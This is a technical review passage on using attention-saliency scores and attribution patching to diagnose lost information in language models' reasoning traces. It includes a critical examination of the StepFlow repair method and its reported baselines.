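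Normalisation does not correct the underestimate either. If a second link supplies the remaining 2 logits of the 12-logit lead, the shares are 83% and 17%, but removing the second link alone would raise the loss by about 0.00004, roughly 3,000 times less than removing the first.

### The cost for a long trace

Scoring every link to one wrong token takes a single backward pass. Xu and colleagues need a separate pass for each token they score, and their models can write up to 32,768 tokens, so fully mapping a trace of that length would take more than 30,000 passes. Adding up the tokens' losses and running one pass would take far less compute, but the gradient for an attention weight would then mix its effects on all later tokens.

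Storing attention weights can also take too much memory. For a trace of 32,768 tokens, the attention matrix of one head has about 1.1 billion entries. At two bytes per entry, storing the matrices for a model with 1,024 heads would take about two terabytes. Processing each matrix row by row avoids storing all of it at once. A researcher who has already chosen one wrong token to study needs only one row per head, or about 34 million weights in total.

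### Saturation, cancellation and curvature

The saliency score is a special case of *attribution patching*, which estimates what would happen if an experimenter replaced any internal value n with another value n′:

estimated change in loss = (n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n

For the saliency score, n is an attention weight and n′ is zero, whereas attribution patching usually takes n′ from a run on a different prompt. Zero is an unusual reference for an attention weight, since a head's weights always sum to 1 in normal operation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that score a model's inputs, stresses that such scores depend on the chosen reference value and that gradient scores have a causal meaning only under further assumptions.

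Attribution patching is attractive because it is fast. It estimates the effects of all components from two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas actual patching needs a forward pass for every component. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimate as a filter, then patching the components with the highest estimates. Patching shows which of those estimates were too high, but components whose effects were underestimated never get tested. This is a serious weakness in a search for lost information, because an underestimated connection looks just like a missing one.

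They identify two common causes of such misses. One is a saturated softmax. If a head attends to two tokens and the first token's softmax input is 5 higher than the second's, the first gets a weight of 0.993. Replacing the first token's key, the vector that helps determine how much the head attends to it, might make its input 5 lower than the second's and reduce its weight to 0.007. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so a linear estimate predicts a fall of only 0.07.

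The improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax with the replacement and multiplies the true changes in the attention weights by their gradients, as in the calculation for masking token A. Doing this for all heads takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The saliency score avoids this failure because it starts after the softmax, but saturation in later layers can still affect it.

The other cause is cancellation. A component may raise the loss directly by 1.0 and lower it indirectly, through later layers, by 0.9, for a total effect of 0.1. If the indirect effect is estimated as −0.99, a 10% error, the total appears to be 0.01. AtP\* reduces this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates, which takes an extra backward pass for each layer. In tests on open Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution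 patching found the important components with less computation than the other approximations, and AtP\* missed fewer of them.

Neither fix removes the linear approximation of the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series. If δ is the change in the component's activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, the corrected estimate is

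∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here M is the log-probability of the correct token and ∇M is its gradient. One extra backward pass gives the quadratic term without building the full matrix H. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide δ into several steps and recompute both terms at each step.

The next table gives some of their results for attention heads. Each error is an average over the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to complete a sentence by choosing the right name from two.

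| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works very well on names in GPT-2 and Llama but hardly helps with factual recall, where even five steps remove less than a tenth of the error. In Pythia 410M, the change in activation is so large that a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. In the example with the 12-logit lead, the quadratic term undershoots, raising the estimate only from 0.00006 to 0.0004, while five steps give 0.083, much closer to the true 0.127.

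Zhang and Wang also tested whether the curvature of a component's own activation function could explain the error. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it, and a correction based on the local curvature gave errors above 750%. Reliable corrections therefore have to include the downstream network.

Dividing the size of the quadratic term by the size of the linear one gives a ratio that can flag doubtful estimates. In Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. Computing the ratio already requires the one-step correction, so flagging saves computation mainly compared with running several steps for every component. All these tests used short prompts and a single target token, so the error rates may differ in a trace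 of several thousand tokens.

GIM, a method from Edin and colleagues, changes the backward pass instead. It flattens the softmax when computing gradients so that duplicated information still gets credit, and makes two other adjustments. On a benchmark for finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, GIM scored 2.13 on average, against 0.93 for a standard form of attribution patching. But Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

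The two results are compatible because GIM estimates the effect of changing several interacting parts together, while Zhang and Wang measured the effect of changing one head at a time. The joint effect is relevant for the two copies of +36sinθ, and the individual effect is relevant when a single head is knocked out.

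## Averaging scores over the question, the prompt and the reasoning

A trace of 300 tokens has about 45,000 links between tokens, and every head in every layer gives each link its own weight. To compare traces, researchers average the saliency scores over whole segments, such as the question and the reasoning, and check whether the averages differ between right and wrong answers. However, the length of a trace can change these averages as much as a real failure can.

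### The mean score between two segments

For an earlier segment X and a later segment Y, the mean score is

S(X→Y) = (1 / (|X| · |Y|)) · Σ_{i in Y} Σ_{j in X} s_ij

Here s_ij is the score of the link from token j to the later token i, and |X| and |Y| are the numbers of tokens in the two segments. Most studies also average the scores over layers and either sum or average them over heads.

With a question of 100 tokens and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the mean covers 100,000 links and can easily miss the one that matters. If a model fails to use a condition because a single link with a score of 0.3 is missing, the mean drops by 0.000003, which is only 0.3% if the mean is otherwise 0.001. Segment means can only detect broad changes, in which the model draws less on the question as a whole.

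Averaged scores can also suggest that the model has lost information when it hasn't. Many traces begin by restating the conditions of the problem. If later steps draw on the restatement, their links to the original question weaken, although the model still has all the information it needs.

### Why longer traces score lower

Suppose researchers normalise the scores to add up to 1 at each position, and the scores are spread evenly over the text so far. Each earlier token's score at position t is then about 1/t, so it falls by 90%, from 0.01 at token 100 to 0.001 at token 1,000, even if the model's reasoning has not failed.

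This carries over to the segment means. If the question has q tokens and the trace ends at position T, the mean score from the question to the reasoning is about

ln(T/q) / (T − q)

For a 100-token question, this gives 0.0055 with 200 tokens of reasoning and 0.0024 with 1,000. Since wrong answers tend to have longer traces, length alone could make the question look twice as influential in right answers. Raw scores have the same problem because the attention weight is one of their two factors.

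Real attention is uneven, but measurements also show the 1/t trend. *LaPA²* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied prefixes that steer a model towards a topic or tone. It shows that if the softmax inputs have the same distribution at every position, the expected attention on the prefix is its length divided by the total length. Curves of the form C/(t + D) fitted the paper's measurements well. The steering also weakened as the text went on. With one method, the first half of 512-token texts matched the requested sentiment 92% of the time and the second half 75%.

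So dilution may be more than a measurement problem. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) followed two different prompts with the same human-written text and measured how far apart the model's internal vectors were. In trained models, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the distance from the prompt and α is between 0.55 and 0.7. At ten times the distance, 20% to 28% of the difference remains, compared with 10% if it shrank as 1/t, the rate for evenly spread attention. The prompt's influence through the internal vectors therefore fades, but in ordinary use the model writes its own text and can also carry the prompt forward in words.

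### Correcting for length

The simplest correction is to multiply each normalised score by t, so that a score of 1 means an even share of the attention. This works badly for heads that focus on one token. If a head's softmax input is 10 higher for one token than for every other token, that token gets 99.6% of the attention at position 100 and 95.7% at position 1,000. Multiplying by t turns this slight decline into a nearly tenfold rise. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) makes the related point that attention selects well as long as the tokens it needs are a small fraction of the context.

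A better measure is the ratio r between the average score of a question token and the average score of any other token at the same position. If the question has q tokens and receives a share A of the total score at position t,

r = (A / (1 − A)) · ((t − q) / q)

If the tokens of a 100-token question score twice as much as the rest (r = 2), the question's share is 40% at position 400 and 9.5% at position 2,000. This decline is entirely due to dilution. If a failed trace shows a share of 5% at position 2,000, r has fallen to 1, so the question's tokens are also scoring lower relative to the rest. *SharpDraft* (2026), a study on speeding up text generation, similarly separates the effect of having more tokens from a change in contrast between the most attended tokens and the rest.

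Models often favor recent text, which also lowers the question's score as the trace grows, and the ratio does not correct for this. The safest comparison is therefore between right and wrong traces for the same question, at the same position and before the first error.

A length correction can also remove too much. If models lose track of conditions because of ordinary dilution, the corrected score will look normal at the point where a model loses track of one. Reporting both the corrected and uncorrected scores makes sense.

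### Right and wrong answers to school problems

Yuan and colleagues used segment means to study why a model answers a question correctly with one prompt and incorrectly with another. Their prompts are short instructions placed after the question, such as "Let's think step by step" or "Don't think. Just feel." They ran Qwen-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and sampled 50 traces with right answers and 50 with wrong ones.

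The mean scores from question to prompt, from question to reasoning and from prompt to reasoning were all higher in traces with correct answers. In those traces, the flow from question to prompt peaked markedly in the early layers. The flow from question to reasoning was weaker and stayed low through most layers, whether or not the answer was correct. Yuan and colleagues concluded that a successful model first gathers the question's content at the prompt, then draws on both the question and the prompt while reasoning.

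Part of this pattern would appear even if attention were spread uniformly. The prompt comes directly after the question, where there are few other tokens to attend to, so the question-to-prompt links would still have a higher mean score. Yuan and colleagues report no control for length and did not pair right and wrong traces by problem, so the wrong traces may come from harder problems and be longer.

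Uncertainty is a less likely explanation. If Qwen was less sure of its wrong answers, the gradients for those answers would have been larger and should have raised their scores, but Yuan and colleagues found lower scores.

The finding has since been repeated in newer reasoning models. Xu and colleagues compared correct and wrong traces for the same problems and found that the correct traces keep a visible link to the question in the early layers, which the wrong ones largely lose. Because the problems are the same, their difficulty can't explain the difference, but the length of the traces still could.

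### Choosing a prompt by its score

If weak flow from the question signals a wrong answer, the scores should help in picking a better prompt. Yuan and colleagues computed a weighted sum of the three means for each of nine prompts. In one version of their method, they took the three prompts with the highest sums and combined their answers by voting. They report that this version beat the best single prompt by 2 to 4 points, though across six tasks and two models the gains ranged from 1.3 to 3.4 points.

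The versions that rely on the score alone did much worse. One tries the prompts in turn and stops at the first whose score passes a threshold. It did worse than the best single prompt in 5 of the 12 cases and was only 0.1 points better on average. Another uses only the top-scoring prompt, and it did worse than the best single prompt on all three tasks for which Yuan and colleagues give results. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it reached 53.0%, compared with 56.7% for the best single prompt.

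The threshold also needs careful tuning. With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the best single prompt scored 64.5%. Yuan and colleagues tried five thresholds. Two of them beat that score, and the better one gave their main result of 65.4%. Raising that threshold by about 9% lowered accuracy to 62.8%.

The scores seem to contain some information about which answers to discard. On GSM8K, the vote among the three top-scoring prompts reached 66.3%, while a plain majority vote over seven prompts, after removing two poor ones, reached 57.8%. On SVAMP, an easier set of word problems, the two were almost equal, at 77.3% and 77.0%.

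Yuan and colleagues report no comparison with signals that take less compute, such as the model's probability for its own answer or the length of the trace. A vote among the three prompts that work best overall would also have been a useful baseline. The gain over the best single prompt shrank to between 0.6 and 1.8 points with the larger Llama 3 70B. Yuan and colleagues never changed the attention, so they have only correlational evidence that weak flow from the question causes wrong answers.

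### Disordered and irrelevant premises

Another way to study lost premises is to make them harder to find. *Concise and Organized Perception Facilitates Reasoning in Large Language Models* did this with ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles made of facts and if-then rules. It analysed 1,200 samples with Llama-2-13B-Chat under three conditions. In the first, the puzzle contained only the premises the proof needs, in the order the proof uses them. The second condition shuffled these premises, and the third kept them in order but mixed in irrelevant ones.

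The study averaged scores over pairs of sentences and normalised them for each step the model wrote. The table gives the results for the first five layers.

| Measure | Ordered | Shuffled | Irrelevant premises added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the first step's score from the right starting premise | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Samples in which that premise has the highest score | 65% | 18% | 16% |
| Share of a step's score from the two steps before it | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

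The study interprets the first two rows as difficulty finding where to begin, and the third as a tendency to rely too heavily on the most recent steps.

The normalisation explains at least part of the low scores in the last column. With 6 premises, an even spread gives each a sixth of the total, and with 18 it gives each an eighteenth. Adding irrelevant premises therefore lowers each premise's share, even if the model handles them well.

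Shuffling keeps the number of premises the same, so that number can't explain the drop from 0.34 to 0.20. The drop could instead come from a bias towards whichever premise is listed first. The ordered version lists the right starting premise first, so a model with this bias would score well there and badly after shuffling, whether or not it can identify a good starting point. Comparing ordered puzzles with shuffled ones that still begin with the starting premise would help to separate this bias from the ability to identify a starting point.

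The ProofWriter results replicated in Qwen-14B-Chat. The results were much weaker on school maths problems with shuffled sentences, where shuffling significantly lowered the score of the right starting sentence in only one of four comparisons (two models, two groups of layers each).

These comparisons are between kinds of input, and each kind includes both right and wrong answers. One other analysis comes closer to studying errors. When Qwen-14B-Chat wrote down a premise that wasn't in the puzzle, the share from the two preceding steps was 0.66 in the ordered condition, against an average of 0.60. Xu and colleagues found something similar in the early layers of newer models, where wrong traces concentrate their scores on the current step and its neighbours.

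The study then took 196 puzzles that need five inference steps and used the known proofs to remove irrelevant premises and sort the rest. This raised accuracy from 35.9% to 71.9%. It also had models do the sorting themselves, by first linking related premises and then keeping those connected to the question. On the hardest ProofWriter puzzles, this raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 53.5% to 88.7% and that of GPT-4o from 77.3% to 96.5%. Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort and filter the premises in a single stage didn't help.

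This is good evidence that clutter and disorder cause errors, including in models much stronger than Llama 2. We can't conclude much from it about whether they do so by weakening the links that the saliency map shows, because rewriting the input changes everything the model computes. The sorting method doesn't use saliency scores, so its success doesn't show that those scores are good for choosing premises.

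### Blocking isolated tokens

Worked examples in the input can also mislead a model. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Llama 3 8B answered a question using a fact from an unrelated worked example, that each jar can hold 160 quarters. The token "160" had a high saliency score where the error occurred, although little information had flowed into it from the surrounding text. Yan and colleagues suspected that such isolated tokens are especially likely to distract a model.

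To collect errors of this kind, they ran the 1,319 GSM8K test problems with each of 45 worked examples. For 347 problems, Llama 3 8B answered correctly with more than 90% of the examples but not all of them. They paired each of these problems with an example that had led to a wrong answer, which keeps the question constant while the outcome changes.

They reviewed 180 of the errors by hand. The model had copied from the example in 17 cases, miscalculated in 41, gone wrong in a reasoning step in 57 and repeated itself in 65. After looking more closely at ten cases of each kind, they estimate that isolated tokens caused about 60% of the errors. That estimate is hard to interpret without a count of how often the same pattern occurs in correct answers.

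To avoid a backward pass for every token, their method uses only attention weights. In each layer, it flags a token in a worked example if the token's attention to itself, averaged over heads, exceeds 1/i, where i is the token's position in the example. This threshold corrects for length, because 1/i is the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly. The method then zeroes the attention from the current output position to the flagged tokens.

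On AQuA, a set of 254 multiple-choice algebra problems, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 40.9% to 46.9%, or 15 more correct answers. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 70.3% to 71.2%. Llama 3 70B did not improve on GSM8K, and its largest gain on any of six tasks was 1.3 points, so the problem may matter less in larger models.

This experiment changes the attention directly, unlike the experiments on prompts and premises. Yan and colleagues also tried blocking all attention to the worked examples. That reduced the distraction too, but lowered accuracy on problems the model normally gets right and made the model write out its reasoning less often. Blocking attention only to selected tokens avoided both drawbacks.

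The important missing control is to block the same number of randomly chosen tokens. It matters most for the 347 selected errors, because the model gets these problems right with nearly every other worked example, so almost any disturbance might restore the right answer. Also, "=", "<<" and ">>" make up over a fifth of the flagged tokens, and GSM8K uses the double brackets to mark calculations. The method may therefore help mainly by hiding formatting, which would be useful but has little to do with taking facts out of context.

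### Masking the evidence in a passage

A more direct test is to mask the links that a saliency map shows to be important. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *METER*, using multiple-choice questions about causes and effects. Each passage comes with three questions. One asks for a cause or effect that the passage states, one asks what will happen if someone takes a new action, and one asks what would have happened if a past event had been different.

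For 500 samples, annotators marked the evidence needed for the answer. Li and colleagues averaged Qwen3-4B's scores separately for each of five kinds of links: from the evidence to the option the model chose, from the rest of the passage to that option, from the question to that option, from that option to the position where the model answers, and all other links. The five averages add up to 1.

For questions about stated causes, the evidence received 16.9% of the total when the answer was right and 12.5% when it was wrong. The rest of the passage received 9.5% for right answers and 12.6% for wrong ones. The question's share, like the evidence's, was lower for wrong answers, as Yuan and colleagues found. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same differences. The models answered without written reasoning, so longer traces cannot explain these differences.

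They can still come from the normalisation. For all three kinds of question, the links from the option to the answer position took a larger share in wrong answers, which leaves less for the other links. The last two columns of the table remove this effect by dividing the evidence share by the total for the three kinds of links into the chosen option.

| Question | Evidence share, right | Evidence share, wrong | Part of links into the option, right | Part of links into the option, wrong |
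|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated cause or effect | 16.9% | 12.5% | 32.9% | 26.7% |
| New action | 11.4% | 9.4% | 24.6% | 22.4% |
| Changed past | 11.0% | 9.9% | 24.0% | 23.8% |

The correction leaves most of the gap for stated causes, where the evidence figure is 19% lower for wrong answers than for right ones, compared with 26% before. For new actions the gap halves, from 18% to 9%, and for the changed past it nearly disappears.

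Even for stated causes, the lower score may be a result of the wrong choice. The right option restates a cause or effect from the passage, so it resembles the evidence. The most common wrong choice is a true but irrelevant fact, which resembles other parts of the passage. If tokens attend to similar wording, a right choice will link to the evidence and a wrong one to the rest of the passage, regardless of why the model chose it. Measuring the flow from the evidence to the *correct* option in both groups would avoid this problem.

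In the masking test, Li and colleagues blocked attention from the options to the evidence in the first 24 layers of Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on stated causes fell from 82.7% to 57.9%. Blocking the same links in the later layers changed nothing. The model evidently relies on this route for many of its right answers and no longer uses it by the last layers. The result doesn't establish that a weak route caused the errors in the unmasked runs. The test also lacks a control that masks an equally long stretch of irrelevant text.

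On the other two kinds of question, masking the evidence in the early layers left accuracy largely unchanged, at about 53% for new actions. But right answers to those questions had also shown a higher evidence share than wrong ones, 11.4% against 9.4%. A route's score can therefore differ between right and wrong answers even when the route contributes little to accuracy. Some of the evidence may still have reached the options through the question, which comes between the passage and the options, because the mask did not block that route.

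Li and colleagues also tried strengthening the evidence by repeating it in the input. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.6 points across three models and the three kinds of question, and the evidence score also rose. But the repetition also marks which sentences the annotators considered essential, and this hint alone could have produced the gain. With the repetition, Qwen3-4B also chose options that reverse cause and effect more often, 35 times instead of 22 on the new-action questions. Repeating the evidence draws attention to the right events, but an option that states them in the wrong order contains the same words.

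## Mapping a long trace step by step and trying to repair it

Segment averages can show that wrong traces draw less on the question, but not which of a hundred or more steps lost the connection. Xu and colleagues, whose paper contains the lost sine term, therefore score every pair of steps separately. This method, *Step-Saliency*, revealed two patterns in wrong traces. They then built *StepFlow*, a repair meant to counteract both patterns while the model writes. StepFlow raised every score they report, in one case by almost 12 points. The baselines and what the repair actually changes make these gains weaker evidence than they appear that broken information flow causes errors.

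### From token scores to a step map

Step-Saliency starts from row-normalised saliency scores. It divides the trace into the question, the reasoning steps and the answer segment, and averages the scores of all links from one part to another. This produces a map in which each row is a step and each column is a part of the trace that the step could draw on. For a trace of 10,000 tokens and 150 steps, this reduces about 50 million links per layer to about 11,600 entries.

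A step that draws mostly on itself has a high value on the map's diagonal. A step that uses a result from thirty steps earlier should have a visible entry far from the diagonal. Each layer has its own map, and Xu and colleagues average the maps separately for the bottom quarter of layers, which they call shallow, and the top quarter, which they call deep.

Two numbers summarise the maps. I_T measures how strongly the reasoning draws on itself, and a high value in the shallow layers suggests that the model is underusing the question. I_S measures how strongly the answer segment draws on itself, and a high value in the deep layers suggests that the model is underusing its reasoning when it states the answer.

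### Two patterns in wrong traces

Xu and colleagues call the first pattern *Shallow Lock-in*. In wrong traces, the shallow layers concentrate on the current step and hardly use the question or earlier steps. In the other pattern, *Deep Decay*, the deep layers gradually lose their links to the reasoning, and the answer segment draws increasingly on itself and the last few steps.

Neither pattern is necessarily a fault. If the last steps of a trace work out the result, the answer segment needs little else. Longer traces also dilute the links to the question, and wrong traces tend to be longer.

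Part of the Shallow Lock-in in gpt-oss-20b comes from its architecture. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every other layer in both models can attend only to the latest 128 tokens. The smaller model has 24 layers, so soon after the reasoning begins, three of its six shallow layers can no longer attend to the question. This happens in both correct and incorrect traces, and only a difference between them could point to a cause of errors.

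### How StepFlow changes the computation

StepFlow has one component for each pattern. The *Odds-Equal Bridge* works in the shallow layers and guarantees the question a minimum share of every head's attention. At each position in the reasoning, it sorts the tokens into the question, the reasoning so far, and the rest. If the question's share is below the minimum, the Bridge raises it to the minimum and takes the difference from the reasoning so far. To do this, it adds log(new share / old share) to each group's attention logits (the softmax inputs).

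Suppose the floor is 0.15, the default setting, and a head gives the question only 0.05 of its attention:

| Group | Old share | New share | Logit shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.05 | 0.15 | ln(0.15 / 0.05) = +1.10 |
| Reasoning so far | 0.60 | 0.50 | ln(0.50 / 0.60) = −0.18 |
| Rest | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

The new shares add up to 1, so the softmax reproduces them exactly. All weights within a group change by the same factor, so every question token's weight triples and every reasoning token's weight falls by a sixth.

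The change can be much larger late in a trace. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a question of 100 tokens gets 0.5% at position 20,000, and raising that to a floor of 15% multiplies the weight of each question token by 30. The Bridge applies the floor to every shallow head below it, including any head that normally copies from the previous token. In the answer segment, the floor applies to attention on the reasoning instead of the question. It probably changes little there, since thousands of reasoning tokens usually get more than 15% anyway.

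The other component, *Step Momentum Injection*, works in the deep layers. At the first token of each new step, it averages the value vectors v_k of the previous step P and adds a small multiple of the average to the model's internal vector h:

h + α · (1/|P|) · Σ_{k in P} v_k

With the chosen α of 0.06 and a previous step of 40 tokens, each token's vector has a weight of 0.0015. The formula doesn't work as written in gpt-oss-20b because the residual stream has 2,880 numbers per position, while the value vectors have 512, or 4,096 if repeated for every head. The implementation must therefore convert one format into the other.

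The Injection is an odd remedy for Deep Decay. It acts only at boundaries between reasoning steps, whereas much of Deep Decay concerns the answer segment. It also passes on only the previous step, although Deep Decay partly consists of relying too much on the most recent steps.

The lost sine term shows a similar mismatch. Xu and colleagues print a second trace for the same problem, generated with StepFlow, that keeps +36sinθ and reaches 540. They credit the Bridge with keeping the earlier derivation visible. But both copies of +36sinθ are part of the reasoning, and the Bridge reduces attention to the reasoning when it intervenes. The Injection doesn't target the term either. If each sentence is a step, then at the start of the sine line it adds an average over the cosine sum.

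The extra attention to the question could still have helped, because the 36 comes from the 144 in the problem statement. Or the model may have sampled a better trace by chance. A single pair of traces isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Results on six benchmarks

Xu and colleagues tested three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of R1 (the R1-Distill models), gpt-oss-20b at low and medium reasoning effort, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. They used the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025; AMC23, an easier school competition; MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems; GPQA-D, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions; and LiveCodeBench, which contains programming problems. They averaged scores over 16 runs per problem for AIME and AMC23 and 8 for GPQA-D, and ran MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench once.

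The table gives the accuracy in percent without and with StepFlow, as reported in the April 2026 preprint. The paper appeared in July in the proceedings of ACL, a major computational linguistics conference.

| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH-500 | GPQA-D | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 54.0 → 62.5 | 39.2 → 43.8 | 82.5 → 88.0 | 92.8 → 93.8 | 49.1 → 57.6 | 37.6 → 47.1 |
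| R1-Distill 14B | 69.7 → 72.1 | 50.2 → 57.7 | 87.1 → 89.7 | 93.9 → 94.2 | 59.1 → 63.1 | 53.1 → 59.9 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 72.6 → 74.5 | 54.9 → 66.7 | 93.8 → 95.3 | 94.3 → 95.6 | 62.1 → 64.5 | 57.2 → 63.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 41.8 → 47.9 | 39.1 → 46.5 | 83.9 → 90.0 | 86.2 → 89.6 | 57.1 → 64.0 | 52.4 → 62.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 63.4 → 66.0 | 62.0 → 69.2 | 94.2 → 95.5 | 89.2 → 90.5 | 65.2 → 70.3 | 70.0 → 79.5 |
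| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 → 57.3 | 40.0 → 48.0 | 80.0 → 91.0 | 90.6 → 92.0 | 58.1 → 63.3 | 41.4 → 50.3 |

All 36 scores rose, by 5.4 points on average. The largest of these gains was 11.8 points, for R1-Distill 32B on AIME25, but the same model gained only 1.9 points on AIME24. On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-20b at medium effort gained 3.4 points on easy problems, 13.8 on medium ones and 14.2 on hard ones. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that StepFlow helps most when the model has to carry results through a long chain of reasoning. But the model already solved 90% of the easy problems, which left little room for improvement.

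The paper also compares StepFlow with five other methods that need no retraining, including prompts that ask for a plan and the token-blocking method of Yan and colleagues. Against the best of the five in each case, StepFlow's average lead shrinks to 2.2 points, and it is slightly behind on AMC23 with the 14B model. One of the five only adds a sentence to the prompt suggesting the use of Python, although the model could not run code. That sentence raised R1-Distill 7B from 49.1% to 56.6% on GPQA-D, nearly as much as StepFlow did. A large gain in accuracy therefore does not prove that a method has repaired a specific internal fault.

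### Ablations, layer coverage and compute

To separate the two components, Xu and colleagues ran each one alone on gpt-oss-20b at medium effort:

| Version | AIME25 | GPQA-D | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 62.0 | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| Bridge only | 64.5 | 66.7 | 74.5 |
| Injection only | 64.0 | 67.2 | 75.0 |
| Both | 69.2 | 70.3 | 79.5 |

On AIME25 and GPQA-D, the two together gain more than the sum of their separate gains, and on LiveCodeBench exactly the sum.

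Accuracy fell as StepFlow changed more layers. On AIME25, R1-Distill 32B scored 66.7% when the Bridge covered the bottom quarter of layers and the Injection the top quarter, 64.0% when each covered a third, and 62.3% when each covered half. The same order held for gpt-oss-20b and QwQ on AIME25, and for all three models on GPQA-D.

StepFlow makes each token about a third slower to generate. The next comparison therefore gives the unmodified model more compute, either for longer traces or for several traces and a majority vote. The figures are averages over AIME24 and AIME25 for R1-Distill 32B.

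| Method | Compute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1× | 63.8% |
| Longer trace | 1.35× | 65.0% |
| StepFlow | 1.35× | 70.6% |
| Vote over 2 traces | 2× | 66.5% |
| StepFlow, vote over 2 traces | 2.7× | 73.5% |
| Vote over 4 traces | 4× | 68.5% |
| Vote over 8 traces | 8× | 70.2% |

On these numbers, StepFlow is a bargain, since it slightly beats a vote over eight traces at about a sixth of the compute. But the votes over two traces are puzzling. When two traces disagree, there is no majority. If p is the chance that one trace is right and ties are broken at random, the vote is right with probability

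p² + ½ · 2p(1 − p) = p

which is no better than a single trace. Yet voting over two traces apparently gained 2.7 points here, 2.5 with gpt-oss-20b and 3.2 with QwQ. Either the vote used some further information to break ties, such as the model's confidence, or something other than voting raised these scores. The comparison mentions no tie-breaking rule.

### Checking the baselines

Xu and colleagues state that the runs with and without StepFlow used the same random seeds, which implies that they ran both. But 15 of their 18 scores for the R1-Distill models without StepFlow match published scores to the decimal. Eleven match scores from DeepSeek (2025). The other four, including the 54.9% baseline for the largest gain, match scores that *Light-R1* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists for the same models. The three scores without a match are all for AMC23.

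Fifteen new measurements would be very unlikely to turn out this way by chance. The stated procedure also can't produce a score of 54.9%. Sixteen runs on each of 30 problems make 480 runs, and 263 correct runs round to 54.8%, while 264 make 55.0%. Two of the twelve AIME scores with StepFlow, 74.5% and 48.0%, are impossible for the same reason, so the actual procedure may have differed from the stated one in other ways too.

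If the baselines are copied from other work, the gains also include the effects of any differences in prompts, data and scoring between laboratories. These effects can be as large as many of the gains. Wen and colleagues saw the same model's score vary by more than 3 points with at most 16 runs per problem. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) retested the R1-Distill models with 64 runs per problem in *Evaluation is All You Need*. Using a different version of the AIME problems changed scores by up to 3.9 points, and reordering the answer options in GPQA-D typically changed them by more than 5.

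The preprint's AIME baselines for the R1-Distill models, however, are all within 2 points of the scores that Zhu and colleagues measured. Using their score of 56.6% as the baseline for the 32B model on AIME25 would reduce the gain from 11.8 to 10.1 points. Even the smaller gain is more than these sources of variation would normally explain, so StepFlow probably helped on AIME25. The gains of about 2 points on AIME24 with the 14B and 32B models are much less certain.

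Other baselines look too low. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* retested R1-Distill 7B, and the model card gives scores for gpt-oss-20b. In at least five cases, an unmodified model scored higher elsewhere than the repaired model did in the preprint:

| Model and benchmark | Unmodified, preprint | StepFlow | Unmodified, elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B, AMC23 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 91.5 | *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) |
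| R1-Distill 7B, MATH-500 | 92.8 | 93.8 | 94.1 | *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* |
| R1-Distill 32B, GPQA-D | 62.1 | 64.5 | 67.4 | Zhu and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b medium, AIME24 | 63.4 | 66.0 | 80.0 | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss-20b medium, AIME25 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 72.1 | OpenAI |

The GPQA-D figure of 67.4% is inflated because the right option always came first in that test. The gap for gpt-oss-20b on AIME24 is harder to explain. Part of it may come from the prompt, since OpenAI says that using its chat format correctly is critical for the best performance. If a faulty setup lowered the model's score, StepFlow may have compensated for problems that the model doesn't normally have.

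Raising the reasoning effort is much simpler and helps this model far more. Unmodified gpt-oss-20b solves 91.7% of the AIME25 problems at high effort, compared with 72.1% at medium effort. It writes longer traces at high effort, which should further dilute its attention to the question, but the benefits of more reasoning evidently outweigh any harm from that dilution.

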